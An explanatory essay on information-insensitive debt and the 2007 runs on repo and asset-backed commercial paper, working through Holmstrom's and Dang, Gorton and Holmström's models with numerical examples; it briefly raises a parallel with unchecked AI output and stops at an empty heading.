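# Information-insensitive debt, the runs of 2007, and whether trust in unchecked AI output could turn as suddenly

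## What was the money-like debt of 2007, and why did nobody ask what was behind it?

Debt is information-insensitive when investigating what backs it would cost its holders more than they would gain. Bank deposits are usually like this, and so are many short-term loans between financial firms. Because nobody checks what backs it, such debt circulates almost like cash. Bad news can make investigating worth the cost. The debt is then information-sensitive, and lenders who cannot or will not investigate tend to withdraw their money. Some economists explain the financial crisis that began in the summer of 2007 this way. People now rely on a great deal of text, code and analysis from AI systems without verifying it, which raises the question of whether that trust could collapse as suddenly.

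Holmstrom (2015), in *Understanding the role of debt in the financial system*, starts from two questions the writer Michael Lewis raised about the crisis: how could Wall Street trade securities it knew so little about, and why did no one ask questions? Holmstrom, an economist at MIT, doubts that the purpose was to deceive investors, because much of the trading took place among Wall Street firms and a deception would have needed a very large number of professionals to keep quiet. He also doubts that profit-hungry traders were ignorant for no reason. He thinks a market for short-term debt is supposed to look like this when it is working well. Judging this view requires knowing what the securities were and who was lending against them.

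### Debt, collateral and repo

Suppose a company owes its lenders an amount D, and its assets are worth x when the debt falls due. The lenders receive min(D, x), which is the full debt if the assets cover it and whatever the assets are worth if they don't. The shareholders, who hold the equity, get the remainder, max(x − D, 0). If D is 80 and the assets are worth 100, the lenders get 80 and the shareholders get 20. If the assets are worth only 90, the lenders still get 80, but the shareholders get 10. The lenders lose money only if the assets fall below 80. At 70, they get 70 and the shareholders get nothing. Every change in x therefore matters to a shareholder, while a lender with a decent cushion cares only about large falls.

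Collateral, an asset that the lender may keep or sell if the borrower does not repay, gives a lender the same kind of protection. Holmstrom's example is the pawnshop, which Chinese documents record from about the year 650. Someone who needs cash could sell a watch, but then buyer and seller would have to agree on what it is worth. If the owner pawns it instead, the pawnbroker only has to be confident that the watch would sell for more than the loan, and the owner can get it back by repaying.

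A repurchase agreement, or repo, does this with bonds. The borrower sells a bond and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The difference is the interest. The haircut is the percentage by which the loan falls short of the bond's market value. With a 10 percent haircut, a $100 bond secures a $90 loan, and the borrower has to find the other $10 elsewhere. *Haircuts* (Gorton and Metrick, 2010) describes repo as a kind of bank deposit for institutions with more cash than deposit insurance covers. The lender takes delivery of the bond and can sell it at once if the borrower fails. US law at first protected that right only for government bonds and those of the government-sponsored mortgage companies. Congress extended the protection to mortgage-backed securities in 2005, according to *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's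 2011 report.

No official statistics covered the whole repo market, so its exact size is unknown. The dealers who trade directly with the Federal Reserve reported $4.5 trillion of repo financing in March 2008. Gorton and Metrick think the whole market was likely $10 trillion to $12 trillion, though one of the estimates they cite counts some loans twice. US banks had total assets of about $10 trillion at the time. Most repo debt was very short-term, often overnight.

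Before the crisis, haircuts were zero for every class of bond in the records of one large dealer, which Gorton and Metrick do not claim to be typical. Lenders lent $100 against a bond worth $100, which makes sense only if they thought the bond already had a cushion against losses built into it.

### From mortgages to rated bonds

The bond was often itself a claim on a pool of loans. A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with weak credit. Lenders made about $1.2 trillion of them in 2005 and 2006, according to Gorton and Metrick, and financed about 80 percent by securitization. They sold the loans, thousands at a time, to a special-purpose company that paid for them by issuing bonds. Pooling protects the bondholders against any one borrower's default. The bonds come in layers, or tranches, that take losses in a fixed order.

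The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission studied one such deal in detail, CMLTI 2006-NC2, which its *Staff Data Projects* describes as one of hundreds of its kind. Citigroup assembled it in 2006 from the mortgages of New Century, a large subprime lender. Of every $100 in the deal, $78 sat in senior tranches, $21 in the mezzanine tranches below them, and about $1 in the equity at the bottom. If the mortgages lost $10, the equity would be gone, the mezzanine holders would lose $9 and the senior holders would lose nothing. Losses of $30 would cost the senior holders $8. Their payoff is again min(78, x), where x is now the value of a pool of mortgages instead of a company.

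Rating agencies, chiefly Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, sum up their judgment of each tranche in a few letters, and AAA is the best grade. All the senior tranches of the Citigroup deal were rated AAA. Ratings also had legal force, since US rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many investors could buy nothing else.

A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, repeats the process by buying tranches from many deals, pooling them and issuing tranches of its own. Its investors hold debt-on-debt, meaning debt whose collateral is itself debt. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, the reasoning was again that a pool is safer than a single bond and that tranches let each investor choose a level of risk. CDOs bought most of the mezzanine tranches in the Citigroup deal.

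### Commercial paper and the funds that bought it

Commercial paper is a short-term note that a company sells to raise cash. Asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) is issued by a special-purpose company, called an ABCP program or conduit, whose only business is to hold loans or securities and sell notes to pay for them. The program's sponsor, usually a bank, chooses the assets and often promises to lend to the program if investors stop buying its notes. Banks had a regulatory motive to sponsor programs, since a loan held in one required little or none of the capital it would have required on the bank's own books.

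The size of the ABCP market is known much more reliably than that of repo, because *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis* (Covitz, Liang and Suarez, 2009) used the clearing records of every ABCP trade in the US market in 2007. Almost $1.2 trillion was outstanding in July, about 40 percent of it sponsored by foreign banks. The programs differed a good deal in what they held, and even more in what would happen if investors stopped buying their notes.

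| Type of program | What it held | Programs, July 2007 | Share of the market | Backup if notes did not sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-seller | Receivables and loans from many firms | 98 | 45% ($525 billion) | Credit line, usually from the sponsoring bank |
| Single-seller, non-mortgage | One lender's credit card, car or other loans | 40 | 11% | Often no explicit line; many could delay repayment at a penalty rate |
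| Single-seller, mortgage | Mortgages waiting for securitization | 11 | 2% ($23 billion) | Often no explicit line; many could delay repayment at a penalty rate |
| Securities arbitrage | Long-term securities | 35 | 13% | Full credit line from the sponsoring bank |
| Structured investment vehicle (SIV) | Highly rated securities | 35 | 7% ($84 billion) | Sale of the assets; no full credit line |
| CDO | Securities, without active management | 36 | 4% ($47 billion) | Partial credit line |
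| Hybrid and unclassified | Mixed | n/a | 18% (January) | Varied |

Structured investment vehicles are important to this story despite their 7 percent share. Besides commercial paper, they sold longer-term notes and junior debt that would absorb the first losses. If losses used up too much of the junior debt, a trustee could take over and sell the assets to repay the commercial paper, though this depended on finding buyers.

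More than half of each day's new ABCP matured in one to four days, while the average maturity of the paper outstanding was about 30 days. Both figures can be true because a borrower who uses one-day notes has to sell new ones every day, while a note for two or three months is counted as new only once and then stays outstanding. Covitz and colleagues recorded 693,762 new issues over 251 trading days, or more than 2,700 a day. Most of this was rollover, the replacement of maturing notes with new ones.

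The main buyers were money market mutual funds, which pool customers' cash, buy short-term debt with it and let customers withdraw their money on any day at a stable price, normally $1 a share. A money fund looks like a bank account, but deposit insurance does not cover it, as the Commission notes in a passage that Crane Data reproduces. A fund whose assets fall noticeably below $1 a share has "broken the buck" and can expect its customers to leave, so its managers have little tolerance for a loss or even a late payment.

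Anyone who finances long-term assets this way is exposed to a run, in which many short-term lenders withdraw or refuse to renew at about the same time. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission notes that before the Depression a rumor about a bank could be enough to start one. In a run on a program, lenders let their notes mature and buy no more, and the program has to draw on its sponsor, sell assets or default. That began to happen on a large scale in August 2007.

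### One dollar, from a money fund to a house

Tracing a single dollar shows what each lender knew. The money fund in this example is hypothetical, but the rest of the chain was real.

A saver puts a dollar into the fund. She can see the share price, which does not change, and the name of the firm that runs the fund. Holmstrom notes that funds knew the value of their holdings every day but, under rules that have since changed, had to report it only quarterly and with a 30-day delay. So the saver relies on the firm's reputation and on her right to withdraw her money the next day.

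The fund lends the dollar to Cheyne Finance by buying its commercial paper. Cheyne was a structured investment vehicle run by a London hedge fund, and it held $8.8 billion by the summer of 2007, The Independent reported. It had issued $8 billion of short-term debt to buy securities linked to home loans, according to a Moody's figure in Calculated Risk's *Cheyne Finance SIV Won't Pay Debt* (2007). The fund's manager could see the program's type and the note's due date, yield and rating, but many programs treated their individual holdings as a trade secret. *Cheyne assets disappoint in rescue auction*, a report on the later sale of the portfolio, said that 61 percent of it was residential mortgage securities and another 7 percent was CDOs.

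The manager relied on the rating. Regulators also relied on ratings, limiting money funds to paper in the top two short-term grades or something comparable. Covitz and colleagues think some investors looked no further than the rating, and they cite a guide to ABCP that J.P. Morgan published in August 2007 after numerous questions from investors. In its first paragraph, J.P. Morgan warned that the product "would take volumes to explain completely." Investors also had little money to gain by finding out what was behind the paper. In the first seven months of 2007, overnight ABCP paid on average 2 to 6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than the Federal Reserve's target rate. On a $100 million note held overnight, 5 basis points is about $139.

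Cheyne in turn spent the dollar on the top mezzanine tranche of the Citigroup deal. It was rated AA+, one notch below AAA, and paid a quarter of a percentage point more than the lowest-yielding AAA tranche. Cheyne could see which tranches would take losses before its own. Based on the tranche sizes that the Commission lists, losses had to exceed roughly 18 percent of the pool before Cheyne's tranche lost anything. If each foreclosure recovered half the loan, 36 of every 100 borrowers would have to default first. Cheyne probably had no data on the individual borrowers, however. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, acknowledged that loan-by-loan data was generally not available to investors.

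The rating agencies did get data on the loans from the issuer, but the Commission found that Moody's did not sample or review individual loans. It ran the data through a model in which house prices rose on average across the scenarios and a sharp nationwide fall got little weight. The assumption about prices mattered a great deal because of how lenders had designed subprime mortgages. The interest rate was fixed for two or three years and then rose steeply, so the borrower had to refinance, and a borrower with weak credit could do that only if the house had gained value.

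At the far end, New Century lent the dollar to a home buyer and sold the loan to Citigroup. New Century's staff had the buyer's application, but Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist there, told the Commission that a good loan had come to mean "one that could be sold." Frankel (2009), in *The risk of relying on reputational capital*, writes that the quality of new subprime loans had been visibly deteriorating for some time before 2007. But the people whose money was at stake were several steps away from this information, and each lender in between had a rating, a cushion or an early exit to rely on instead.

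### Adverse selection

Cost and distance partly explain why nobody asked what was behind the debt. Holmstrom's larger point is that asking questions can damage this kind of market through adverse selection, in which an uninformed trader loses by dealing with someone who knows more.

Suppose a repo borrower fails and the lender has to sell the bond it is holding, which is equally likely to be worth 100 or 60. If neither the lender nor the buyer can tell which, they can quickly agree on a fair price of 80. If only the buyer can tell, he pays 80 when the bond is worth 100 and refuses to buy when it is worth 60. The lender then ends up with 80 in cash half the time and a bond worth 60 the other half, an average of 70 instead of 80. The result is no better if only the seller can tell. At a price of 80, only the owners of bad bonds will sell, so buyers offer 60, and the owner of a sound bond who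 needs cash must give up 40 or go without the cash.

In these examples, the bonds haven't changed, and the trouble comes entirely from one side knowing more. Holmstrom therefore argues that a liquid debt market needs both sides to be equally informed, even if neither knows much. He calls the convenient case symmetric ignorance, in which neither side knows more than the other and both know that. Gorton and Metrick agree that equality is easiest to reach when everyone is ignorant. This explains why traders were comfortable without answers, but it doesn't mean they were right about the mortgages, since a market can stay liquid for years while its traders share the same mistaken belief.

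"Nobody" is also a little too strong. Holmstrom cites evidence that some investors had useful information beyond the ratings. The Commission also heard from Arnold Cattani, chairman of a small bank in Bakersfield, California, who once asked his chief financial officer what would happen to the bank's mortgage securities if a borrower in Des Moines defaulted. When the officer could not answer, Cattani told him to sell everything. He did not send anyone to look into the loans because he doubted that the bank could understand them.

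## When is it rational to accept debt without checking it?

A lender who can't tell what an asset is worth can avoid it, as Cattani did, or lend so little against it that its exact value stops mattering. Holmstrom thinks this is why the pawnshop has lasted so long. If the owner of a watch thinks it is worth $500 and the pawnbroker thinks it is worth $300, a loan of $100 still suits them both, because they only need to agree that the watch is worth comfortably more than $100. It does no harm if one of them knows far more about watches than the other. The owner does have to trust the pawnbroker not to lose or sell the watch, which Holmstrom suggests could explain why the early Chinese pawnbrokers were Buddhist monks.

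Financial collateral rarely has a guaranteed minimum value. A mortgage bond could in principle become worth less than almost any loan against it. So the practical question is how much risk can remain before the lender would gain by investigating.

### Putting a number on the reason to check

Holmstrom worked out an answer with the economists Tri Vi Dang and Gary Gorton. Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020), in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, consider a security that pays s(x) when the assets behind it turn out to be worth x. A buyer can have it at a price p, which is no higher than its average payoff. If she doesn't check, she buys. If she pays to check, she learns x before deciding, and she turns the security down whenever it is going to pay less than p. Checking saves her p − s(x) in those cases and nothing in the others. On average it saves her

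value of information = E[max(p − s(x), 0)]

where E stands for the probability-weighted average over all possible values of x. She checks only if this exceeds the cost of checking.

*Opacity and the Optimality of Debt for Liquidity Provision* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2009), an earlier version of the theory, has a simple example. A security pays either 1 or 2 with equal probability, and its price is 1.5. A buyer who doesn't check breaks even on average. If she checks, she refuses the security when it is worth 1, which saves her 0.5 half the time. The value of information is therefore 0.25, which is the most she would pay to check.

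The informed buyer saves exactly what the seller loses, because the seller is left holding a security worth 1 when he could have had 1.5 in cash. Checking therefore moves money from the seller to the buyer, and its cost leaves the two of them poorer in total. Much of the argument for leaving debt unchecked depends on this feature of the model.

### Why debt gives the least reason to check

Compare debt, which pays min(x, D), with any other contract on the same assets with the same average payoff and the same price p.

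Suppose first that the assets turn out to be worth x, which is less than p. No contract can pay out more than the assets are worth, so every buyer gets at most x and overpays by at least p − x. Lenders collect before anyone else, so the holder of the debt gets exactly x and overpays by the smallest amount possible.

If the assets are worth more than p, the debt pays at least p, so the buyer hasn't overpaid. (The face value D can't be below p, since the price is no higher than the average payoff.) Under another contract, the buyer might still have overpaid. Since the buyer never overpays by more with debt than with another contract, whatever the value of x, no contract with the same average payoff can have a lower value of information.

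An example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the assets are equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 2. Debt with a face value of 0.4 pays in full 80 percent of the time and 0.2 on average otherwise, so it is worth 0.36. The assets are worth 1 on average, so a 36 percent share of the equity in a company with no debt is also worth 0.36. The table adds the contract that Dang and colleagues identify as giving buyers the most reason to check, which pays nothing unless the assets do very well.

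| Claim, priced at 0.36 | Buyer overpays if the assets are worth less than | Chance of this | Average overpayment when it happens | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt with face value 0.4 | 0.36 | 18% | 0.18 | 0.0324 |
| 36 percent of the equity | 1 | 50% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| All of the assets if worth more than 1.6, otherwise nothing | 1.6 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.288 |

If checking costs 0.05, the buyer of the equity share investigates, but nobody investigates the debt, even though it defaults one time in five. The debt's buyer accepts that risk because the price already allows for it and because checking would cost her more than it saves.

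When someone issues debt backed by a pool of assets, the reason to investigate moves to whoever holds the remaining claim. In this example, that claim is worth 0.64 and its value of information is about 0.23, seven times that of the debt.

The same arithmetic shows how much the owner of the assets can borrow before lenders start to check. At a price p, the value of information on debt is p²/4 here, which reaches the 0.05 cost of checking when p is about 0.45. An owner who sold equity instead could raise only 0.20. If checking cost 0.10, the limits would rise to about 0.63 for debt and 0.40 for equity. An owner who wants to borrow a lot benefits when his assets are expensive to investigate.

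Pooling assets also reduces the value of information. Suppose two assets like the one above have unrelated values, and a single debt claim on both sells for 0.72. The value of information is about 0.016, compared with a total of 0.065 for two separate debts that sell for 0.36 each. Dang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for securitization, and their proof also assumes that the assets are independent. If the two assets always rose and fell together, pooling would not reduce the value of information at all. A pool of mortgages is somewhere between these two cases, and closer to the second if house prices fall everywhere at once.

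So far, however, the argument doesn't single out ordinary debt. Another contract could pay the full value of the assets up to 0.36, then stay at 0.36 except for a bonus of about 0.065 if the assets are worth more than 1. It is also worth 0.36, and its value of information is also 0.0324. Dang and colleagues rule out such contracts by assuming that a check reveals only whether the odds are good or bad, not the exact value of the assets. A contract with a bonus at the top is worth more when the odds are good, so knowing the odds is useful. The value of ordinary debt changes least with the odds. This version of the proof also requires that payoffs never fall as the assets become more valuable, and that better odds make high values relatively more likely than low ones.

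### Borrowing against debt

The chain from the money fund to the house had debt at nearly every link. Dang and colleagues think there is a good reason to stack debt on debt like this. In their model, a bank invests in a project today and will need cash tomorrow, before the project pays off. It will have to borrow that cash from someone like a hedge fund, which can investigate the project. The bank must choose which claim on the project to hold today and which to issue tomorrow. They prove that debt is the best choice for both.

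Suppose the bank can hold either the debt or the equity share from the example, each worth 0.36, and will need to borrow 0.30 against it. The hedge fund's value of information is 0.0225 if the bank holds the debt and 0.0625 if it holds the equity share. If checking costs 0.05, the hedge fund lends against the debt without checking it but investigates the equity share. The values differ because a lender can't recover more than the collateral pays. If the assets are worth 0.30, the debt pays 0.30, while the equity share pays only about 0.11.

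Debt also holds its value better than the equity share when bad news about the assets becomes public. If the assets' maximum possible value fell from 2 to 1, the debt would lose 11 percent of its value and the equity share would lose half. Good news would raise the equity share's value more, but a bank that needs a fixed sum tomorrow benefits little from that.

Debt backed by other debt is much older than subprime lending. State bonds backed the notes of American "free banks," and bank loans back ordinary deposits. This layering gives lenders less reason to check the collateral and also makes checking harder. Holmstrom points out that if nobody had to discover the exact value of the collateral for the original debt, that value will be even harder to discover once the debt is itself collateral for something else.

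### Two older theories of debt

Gorton and Pennacchi argued in 1990 that people without inside information should trade with debt, because they lose the least to insiders that way. As Dang and colleagues point out, the debt in that model is riskless. Nobody in the model has a reason to check it, so a crisis can't happen. Dang and colleagues also say that the 1990 paper did not formally prove that debt is the best contract. Their own theory allows for debt that may default but that people still accept without checking, which better describes most of the debt involved in the 2007 runs.

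Robert Townsend's 1979 model explains debt differently. The borrower knows how his business has done, but the lender can find out only by paying for an investigation. Debt keeps that expense down because the lender has to investigate only if the borrower fails to pay. Cheaper verification is always better in this model, and the ideal cost is zero, whereas in Dang, Gorton and Holmström's model the ideal cost is infinite.

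The two theories disagree because information serves a different purpose in each. Townsend's lender needs it to collect what the borrower owes. A trader who checks a security before buying it does so to avoid a bad deal, at the seller's expense. Holmstrom treats the two benefits of debt as complementary, since lenders can avoid a precise valuation both when they make the loan and at the end, if the borrower repays in full.

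### The case for keeping people in the dark

Dang and colleagues show that a market can work worse when both sides know everything than when both are ignorant, even though neither side has an advantage over the other in either case. Suppose the owner of some assets needs cash today. The assets will be worth either 60 or 140, with equal probability, and the only available buyer has 100 to spend. If neither knows which it will be, the owner can sell the assets for 100. If both know, he gets 60 in the bad case and only 100 in the good case, because the buyer has no more money, so he raises 80 on average.

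They compare this with Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 result about insurance. Two people can agree to cover each other's medical bills as long as neither knows who will fall ill. Once both find out, the healthy one has no reason to sign. Hirshleifer's result depends on people disliking risk, while the example with the buyer who has only 100 works even if they don't.

It is also hard to give everyone the same knowledge. When someone publishes detailed data about a pool of loans, experts learn more from it than everyone else does, and the others may be worse off than if the data had stayed private. Holmstrom cites a 2012 paper by Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin for this point. The usual presumption is that opacity should worsen adverse selection, because it leaves more room for people to have different information. *Opacity, liquidity and disclosure requirements* (Stenzel and Wagner, 2021) describes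 this presumption as its starting point. Both claims can be true, because opacity makes traders more equal when it hides the information from all of them, but less equal when insiders can still see it.

Holmstrom's examples from outside finance involve rules that limit what every buyer can inspect. The diamond company De Beers sold stones in envelopes. Buyers could check that the weight, color, shape and quality were as described, but they couldn't pick out the best stones. A buyer who refused an envelope lost the right to buy in the future. At wholesale used-car auctions, dealers could look at the outside of a car beforehand, but could open the doors and hood only during the minute and a half or so it spent on the block. These rules save time and reduce expert buyers' advantage. However, the diamond buyers also relied on De Beers' reputation for honesty and on the fact that it would be selling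 to them again. The same rules would be much riskier for buyers if the seller had less to lose, as a lender does if it can sell a bad loan and move on.

Credit ratings may be another example. A rating agency could publish much finer grades than AAA or AA, and Holmstrom suspects that it uses coarse ones so that roughly equal collateral will look equal to investors. Dang and colleagues sketch how this could stop people from checking. In the earlier example, buyers of the 36 percent equity share wanted to investigate at a cost of 0.05. If an agency announces only whether the assets are worth more or less than 1, the share is worth 0.54 with the good grade and 0.18 with the bad one. In both cases the value of information falls to 0.045, below the cost of checking, so nobody checks. But an owner whose assets get the bad grade can raise only half as much as before, and finer grades would produce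 more disappointments of this kind. The agency therefore has to tell buyers just enough to stop them from investigating.

Dang and colleagues extend the argument to complexity. A security that is harder to understand costs more to check, so its issuer can sell more of it before buyers begin to investigate. This is disturbing because an issuer with something to hide would also want complexity. Holmstrom doesn't believe the complex mortgage securities were meant to confuse people, though he thinks the confusion was harmless or even useful until the crisis.

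The most developed version of the case concerns banks. In *Banks as Secret Keepers*, Dang, Gorton and colleagues (2017) ask how a bank can offer deposits with a fixed value when the loans behind them are risky. To illustrate their model, suppose a saver has 100 today and will need 70 tomorrow. A project needs 50 today and has a 90 percent chance of paying 80 the day after tomorrow; otherwise it pays nothing. If the saver funds the project himself, he has 50 left and will be 20 short tomorrow. A second saver will arrive tomorrow with 100 and will need 70 the day after.

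The first saver could buy shares in the project and sell them tomorrow. But by then expert investors can tell whether the project is going to fail, so the shares will fetch either 80 or nothing, and there is a 10 percent chance that they will fetch nothing and leave him with only 50. A bank can do better for him. It takes his 100, puts 50 into the project, and takes in the second saver's 100 tomorrow. After it pays the first saver his 70, it has 80 left, which covers the second saver's needs even if the project fails. This works only if she can't find out beforehand that the project is failing, because if she knew, she would refuse to put 100 into a bank that had at most 80 to give back.

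The bank therefore keeps the details of its loans secret. According to Dang and colleagues, this secrecy also affects which projects banks finance. Banks suit safe projects, which outsiders have little reason to investigate, and projects that are hard to evaluate, which outsiders would find expensive to investigate. Risky projects that are easy to evaluate can raise money more cheaply in capital markets.

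The model assumes that the bank can't interpret the information it is hiding. Otherwise, a bank with good news might want to announce it, and depositors could take silence as a bad sign. There is decent evidence that real banks are opaque. Dang and colleagues cite studies in which bank share prices reacted to the release of quarterly regulatory data, and others in which the results of confidential government examinations eventually showed up in market prices. So investors didn't already know everything that mattered. These studies don't establish that opacity made depositors better off.

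### Money markets and stock markets

Holmstrom complains that people who want to reform money markets often judge them by the standards of the stock market. Because almost any news matters to shareholders, analysts spend a lot of money studying companies, and trading among many investors turns what they learn into a price. This is useful because stock markets, in Holmstrom's view, exist mainly to share risk.

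A money market exists to supply cash quickly. Most deals are between two parties, who look at ratings, maturities and the prices of similar recent trades. Companies that issue new shares spend weeks explaining themselves to investors, while a new bond issue typically sells within a day to buyers who get little information. When Holmstrom was writing, the New York Stock Exchange handled about $100 billion of trades a day, and the amount varied a good deal. Daily repo turnover was several trillion dollars and very stable, because much of it was rollover. An investor can usually stay out of the stock market for a day without much harm, but a borrower may fail if its overnight lenders stay away that long.

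Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden, an economist at the University of Mannheim, objects in a comment published with Holmstrom's paper that this last difference deserves much more attention. Short-term lenders can demand their whole principal when the debt falls due, whereas shareholders can't ask the company for their money back. Von Thadden imagines a bond that pays interest forever and never repays its principal, and a share that the company has to buy back after one period. Only the bond is information-insensitive, but it would be unlikely to cause a crisis, while the share would put the whole investment at stake every period. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the principal is 20 times the annual interest. The formula for the value of information contains no maturity date, so it can explain why lenders don't check but can't by itself explain why they can all demand their money back at once.

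### What the argument assumes

One of the three assumptions that Dang and colleagues call crucial is that the cost of checking is fixed, so a buyer either pays all of it or learns nothing. If she could pay a little to learn a little, some checking would be worthwhile even when the information had little value, and there would be no sharp line between debt that people check and debt that they don't.

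They also assume that the amount of money available to buyers is already fixed. This assumption makes shared ignorance better than shared knowledge. If the buyer in the earlier example had 140 to spend instead of 100, the owner would raise 60 or 140 when both knew the truth. The average would be 100, the same as when neither knew.

Their third assumption is limited liability, meaning that the lender can collect only from the assets behind the debt. If the lender can also collect from the borrower's other resources, it has a reason to investigate those too. Many ABCP programs in 2007 had credit lines from their sponsoring banks, so a careful buyer of their notes would have had to consider the bank as well as the assets.

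The model also leaves out how the information might help decide which loans to make. Its project is already under way, so an investigation can only change who bears the loss. But in the mortgage market, lenders were making new loans every day, and buyers who checked them might have refused the bad ones and discouraged lenders from making more. The 2017 paper deals with part of this problem by having the bank pick a worthwhile project before the secrecy begins. But a lender that sells its loans to buyers who don't examine them may have little reason to choose carefully.

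Opacity that suits a bank may also be bad for everyone else. *The Hidden Costs of Strategic Opacity* presents a model in which banks choose their exposure to one another. They become too interconnected because this makes it harder for investors to use what they know, which can lower welfare and make crises more frequent. Holmstrom accepts a version of this point, writing that money funds were opaque on purpose but that this doesn't make their opacity good for society.

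Finally, buyers calculate the value of information from the probabilities they believe in, which may be wrong. Suppose everyone thinks the assets could be worth anything from 0 to 2, when the true range is 0 to 1. They pay 0.36 for debt that is worth 0.32. They think checking would save them 0.0324 on average, and since it costs 0.05, they don't do it. Checking would actually save them 0.0648 on average. Their decision is rational given what they believe, but it also keeps them from discovering their mistake.

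## What makes lenders start checking all at once?

A shared mistake like this can last for years if nothing contradicts it. Then public news, such as a fall in house prices, makes every lender redo the calculation at about the same time. *The Information View of Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom, 2019) uses a simple loan to show what the news changes. The collateral turns out to be either ample or worthless, and if it is worthless the lender gets nothing back. Checking first would save her, on average, the loan amount times the chance that the collateral is worthless.

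Suppose the loan is 100 and checking costs 1. If there is a 0.5 percent chance that the collateral is worthless, checking would save the lender only 0.5, so she doesn't check. If bad news raises the chance to 2 percent, checking would save her 2 and is worth the cost. The borrower can remove the lender's reason to check by borrowing only 50, since 2 percent of 50 is 1, the same as the cost of checking. If the chance rose to 5 percent, he could borrow only 20 without giving her a reason to check.

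He could offer to pay more interest instead, and a rate of about 2 percent would make up for a 2 percent chance of losing everything. But that only compensates the lender for her average loss. Knowing whether this particular loan will fail would still be just as useful to her. Dang and colleagues think this explains why worried lenders reduce the size of their loans or raise haircuts, rather than charge more as standard theory predicts. They may also ask for more or safer collateral, or lend for a shorter time.

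Before the Civil War, American banks issued their own notes, whose prices adjusted to the risk. The notes traded below face value at a distance from the bank. Dang and colleagues think these discounts reflected the risks well, but the notes were a nuisance to use. They quote an 1896 account in which a merchant looks up a note in a special newspaper, studies it for two or three minutes, and holds it up to the light to look for pinholes. Banks filed their notes on pins, so a note with many holes had probably passed through a bank many times. Lenders in modern money markets avoid this trouble, but when they become suspicious they have no reliable market price to use, so the amount of lending falls instead.

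A riskier security doesn't always give people more reason to check. Measured by variance, a bond that pays 80 instead of 100 one time in a hundred is about four times as risky as a bond that is equally likely to pay 99 or 101. But if both are fairly priced, checking the first bond would save a buyer only 0.2 on average, compared with 0.5 for the second.

### Enough collateral, but not enough cash

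The 2020 paper by Dang and colleagues has a more realistic example. The bank from the previous section buys debt today and will have to borrow against it tomorrow from a hedge fund. It pays 1 for debt with a face value of 1. The debt is almost perfectly safe, because the assets behind it will almost certainly be worth between 1.2 and 2. But there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of bad news tomorrow, which would put the assets' value between 0.2 and 1.2, and the same chance of very bad news, which would put it between 0 and 0.8. Every value within each range is equally likely. The bank will need 0.3 in cash, and the hedge fund can learn the exact value of the assets for 0.001.

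If there is no bad news, the debt is certain to pay 1, so the hedge fund has nothing to learn and the bank borrows its 0.3.

After bad news, the bank's collateral is worth 0.68 on average, which is still more than twice what it needs to borrow. Suppose it asks the hedge fund for an amount p and promises a fair repayment. The hedge fund will have overpaid if the assets turn out to be worth less than p. They can't be worth less than 0.2, so the chance of this is p − 0.2, and the average overpayment when it happens is half of p − 0.2. Multiplying the two gives

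value of information = (p − 0.2)² / 2

For a loan of 0.3, this is 0.005, five times the cost of checking. It falls to the cost of checking, 0.001, when p is 0.2 + √0.002, which is 0.244 (rounded down). If the bank borrows more than that, the hedge fund has a reason to check.

After very bad news, the collateral is worth 0.40 on average. It is worth less than p with probability p/0.8, and in that case the lender overpays by p/2 on average. The value of information is therefore 0.625p², which equals 0.001 when p is 0.04.

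| Public news | Value of the assets | Average value of the collateral | Value of information on a loan of 0.3 | What the bank can borrow without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.3, all it needs |
| Bad | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.005 | 0.244 |
| Very bad | 0 to 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.056 | 0.04 |

The very bad news reduces the value of the collateral by 60 percent and the amount the bank can borrow against it by 87 percent. The bank is still solvent, because the collateral is worth more than the 0.3 it needs, but it can't raise the cash. Holmstrom calls this a "double whammy," because the collateral loses value and the bank can then borrow against only part of the remaining value.

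The bank can borrow much more after the bad news than after the very bad news because the assets are still certain to be worth at least 0.2. That guaranteed minimum covers most of the loan, as the watch did for the pawnbroker. After the very bad news there is no guaranteed minimum, so the loan has to be tiny. If checking cost 0.01 instead of 0.001, the bank could still borrow the full 0.3 after bad news and about 0.126 after very bad news.

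### Borrow less or let the lender look

The bank can instead ask for the full 0.3 and let the hedge fund check the assets. After very bad news, there is a 37.5 percent chance that the hedge fund will find they are worth less than 0.3 and refuse to lend. (The draft prints 38.75 percent, which doesn't match its own distribution.) If the hedge fund does lend, the bank has to promise about 0.302 instead of 0.3 to cover the hedge fund's cost of checking.

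If the bank accepts inspection, it raises 0.1875 on average instead of 0.04. Whether this is worth the extra cost depends on how badly it needs the cash. In one of Dang and colleagues' cases, cash tomorrow is worth only 0.3 percent more to the bank than the same amount later, so it prefers the small loan. In the other, it is worth 40 percent more, so the bank accepts inspection. With these numbers, the bank would switch to accepting inspection when cash tomorrow is worth about 0.7 percent more after very bad news, or about 4 percent more after bad news.

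A bank that valued early cash at a premium of 2 percent would therefore borrow 0.244 after bad news. After very bad news it would ask for 0.3 and get all of it or nothing. So lending need not fall steadily as the news gets worse. Dang and colleagues conclude that regulators would struggle to predict a crisis from collateral prices, because they don't know how urgently borrowers need cash or how much it costs lenders to check.

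When the bank chooses the small loan, the hedge fund never checks anything. The possibility that it might is enough to reduce lending. In a real market, most lenders may not know how to value the collateral, but they can't be sure that nobody else knows. Lending can therefore stop before anyone investigates. This makes the theory difficult to test, because a temptation to investigate is harder to observe than a fall in lending.

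Dang and colleagues describe the collapse of trade as discontinuous, which isn't quite right if the bank responds by borrowing less. If the bad news arrives gradually, the range of possible asset values, always 1 wide, slides downward. The bank can borrow its full 0.3 until the bottom of the range reaches about 0.255. After that, each further fall of 0.01 reduces what it can borrow by 0.01. Borrowing stays the same for a long time and then falls quickly, but the fall is discontinuous only if the bank switches to accepting inspection or the news arrives all at once.

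### How good does the collateral have to look?

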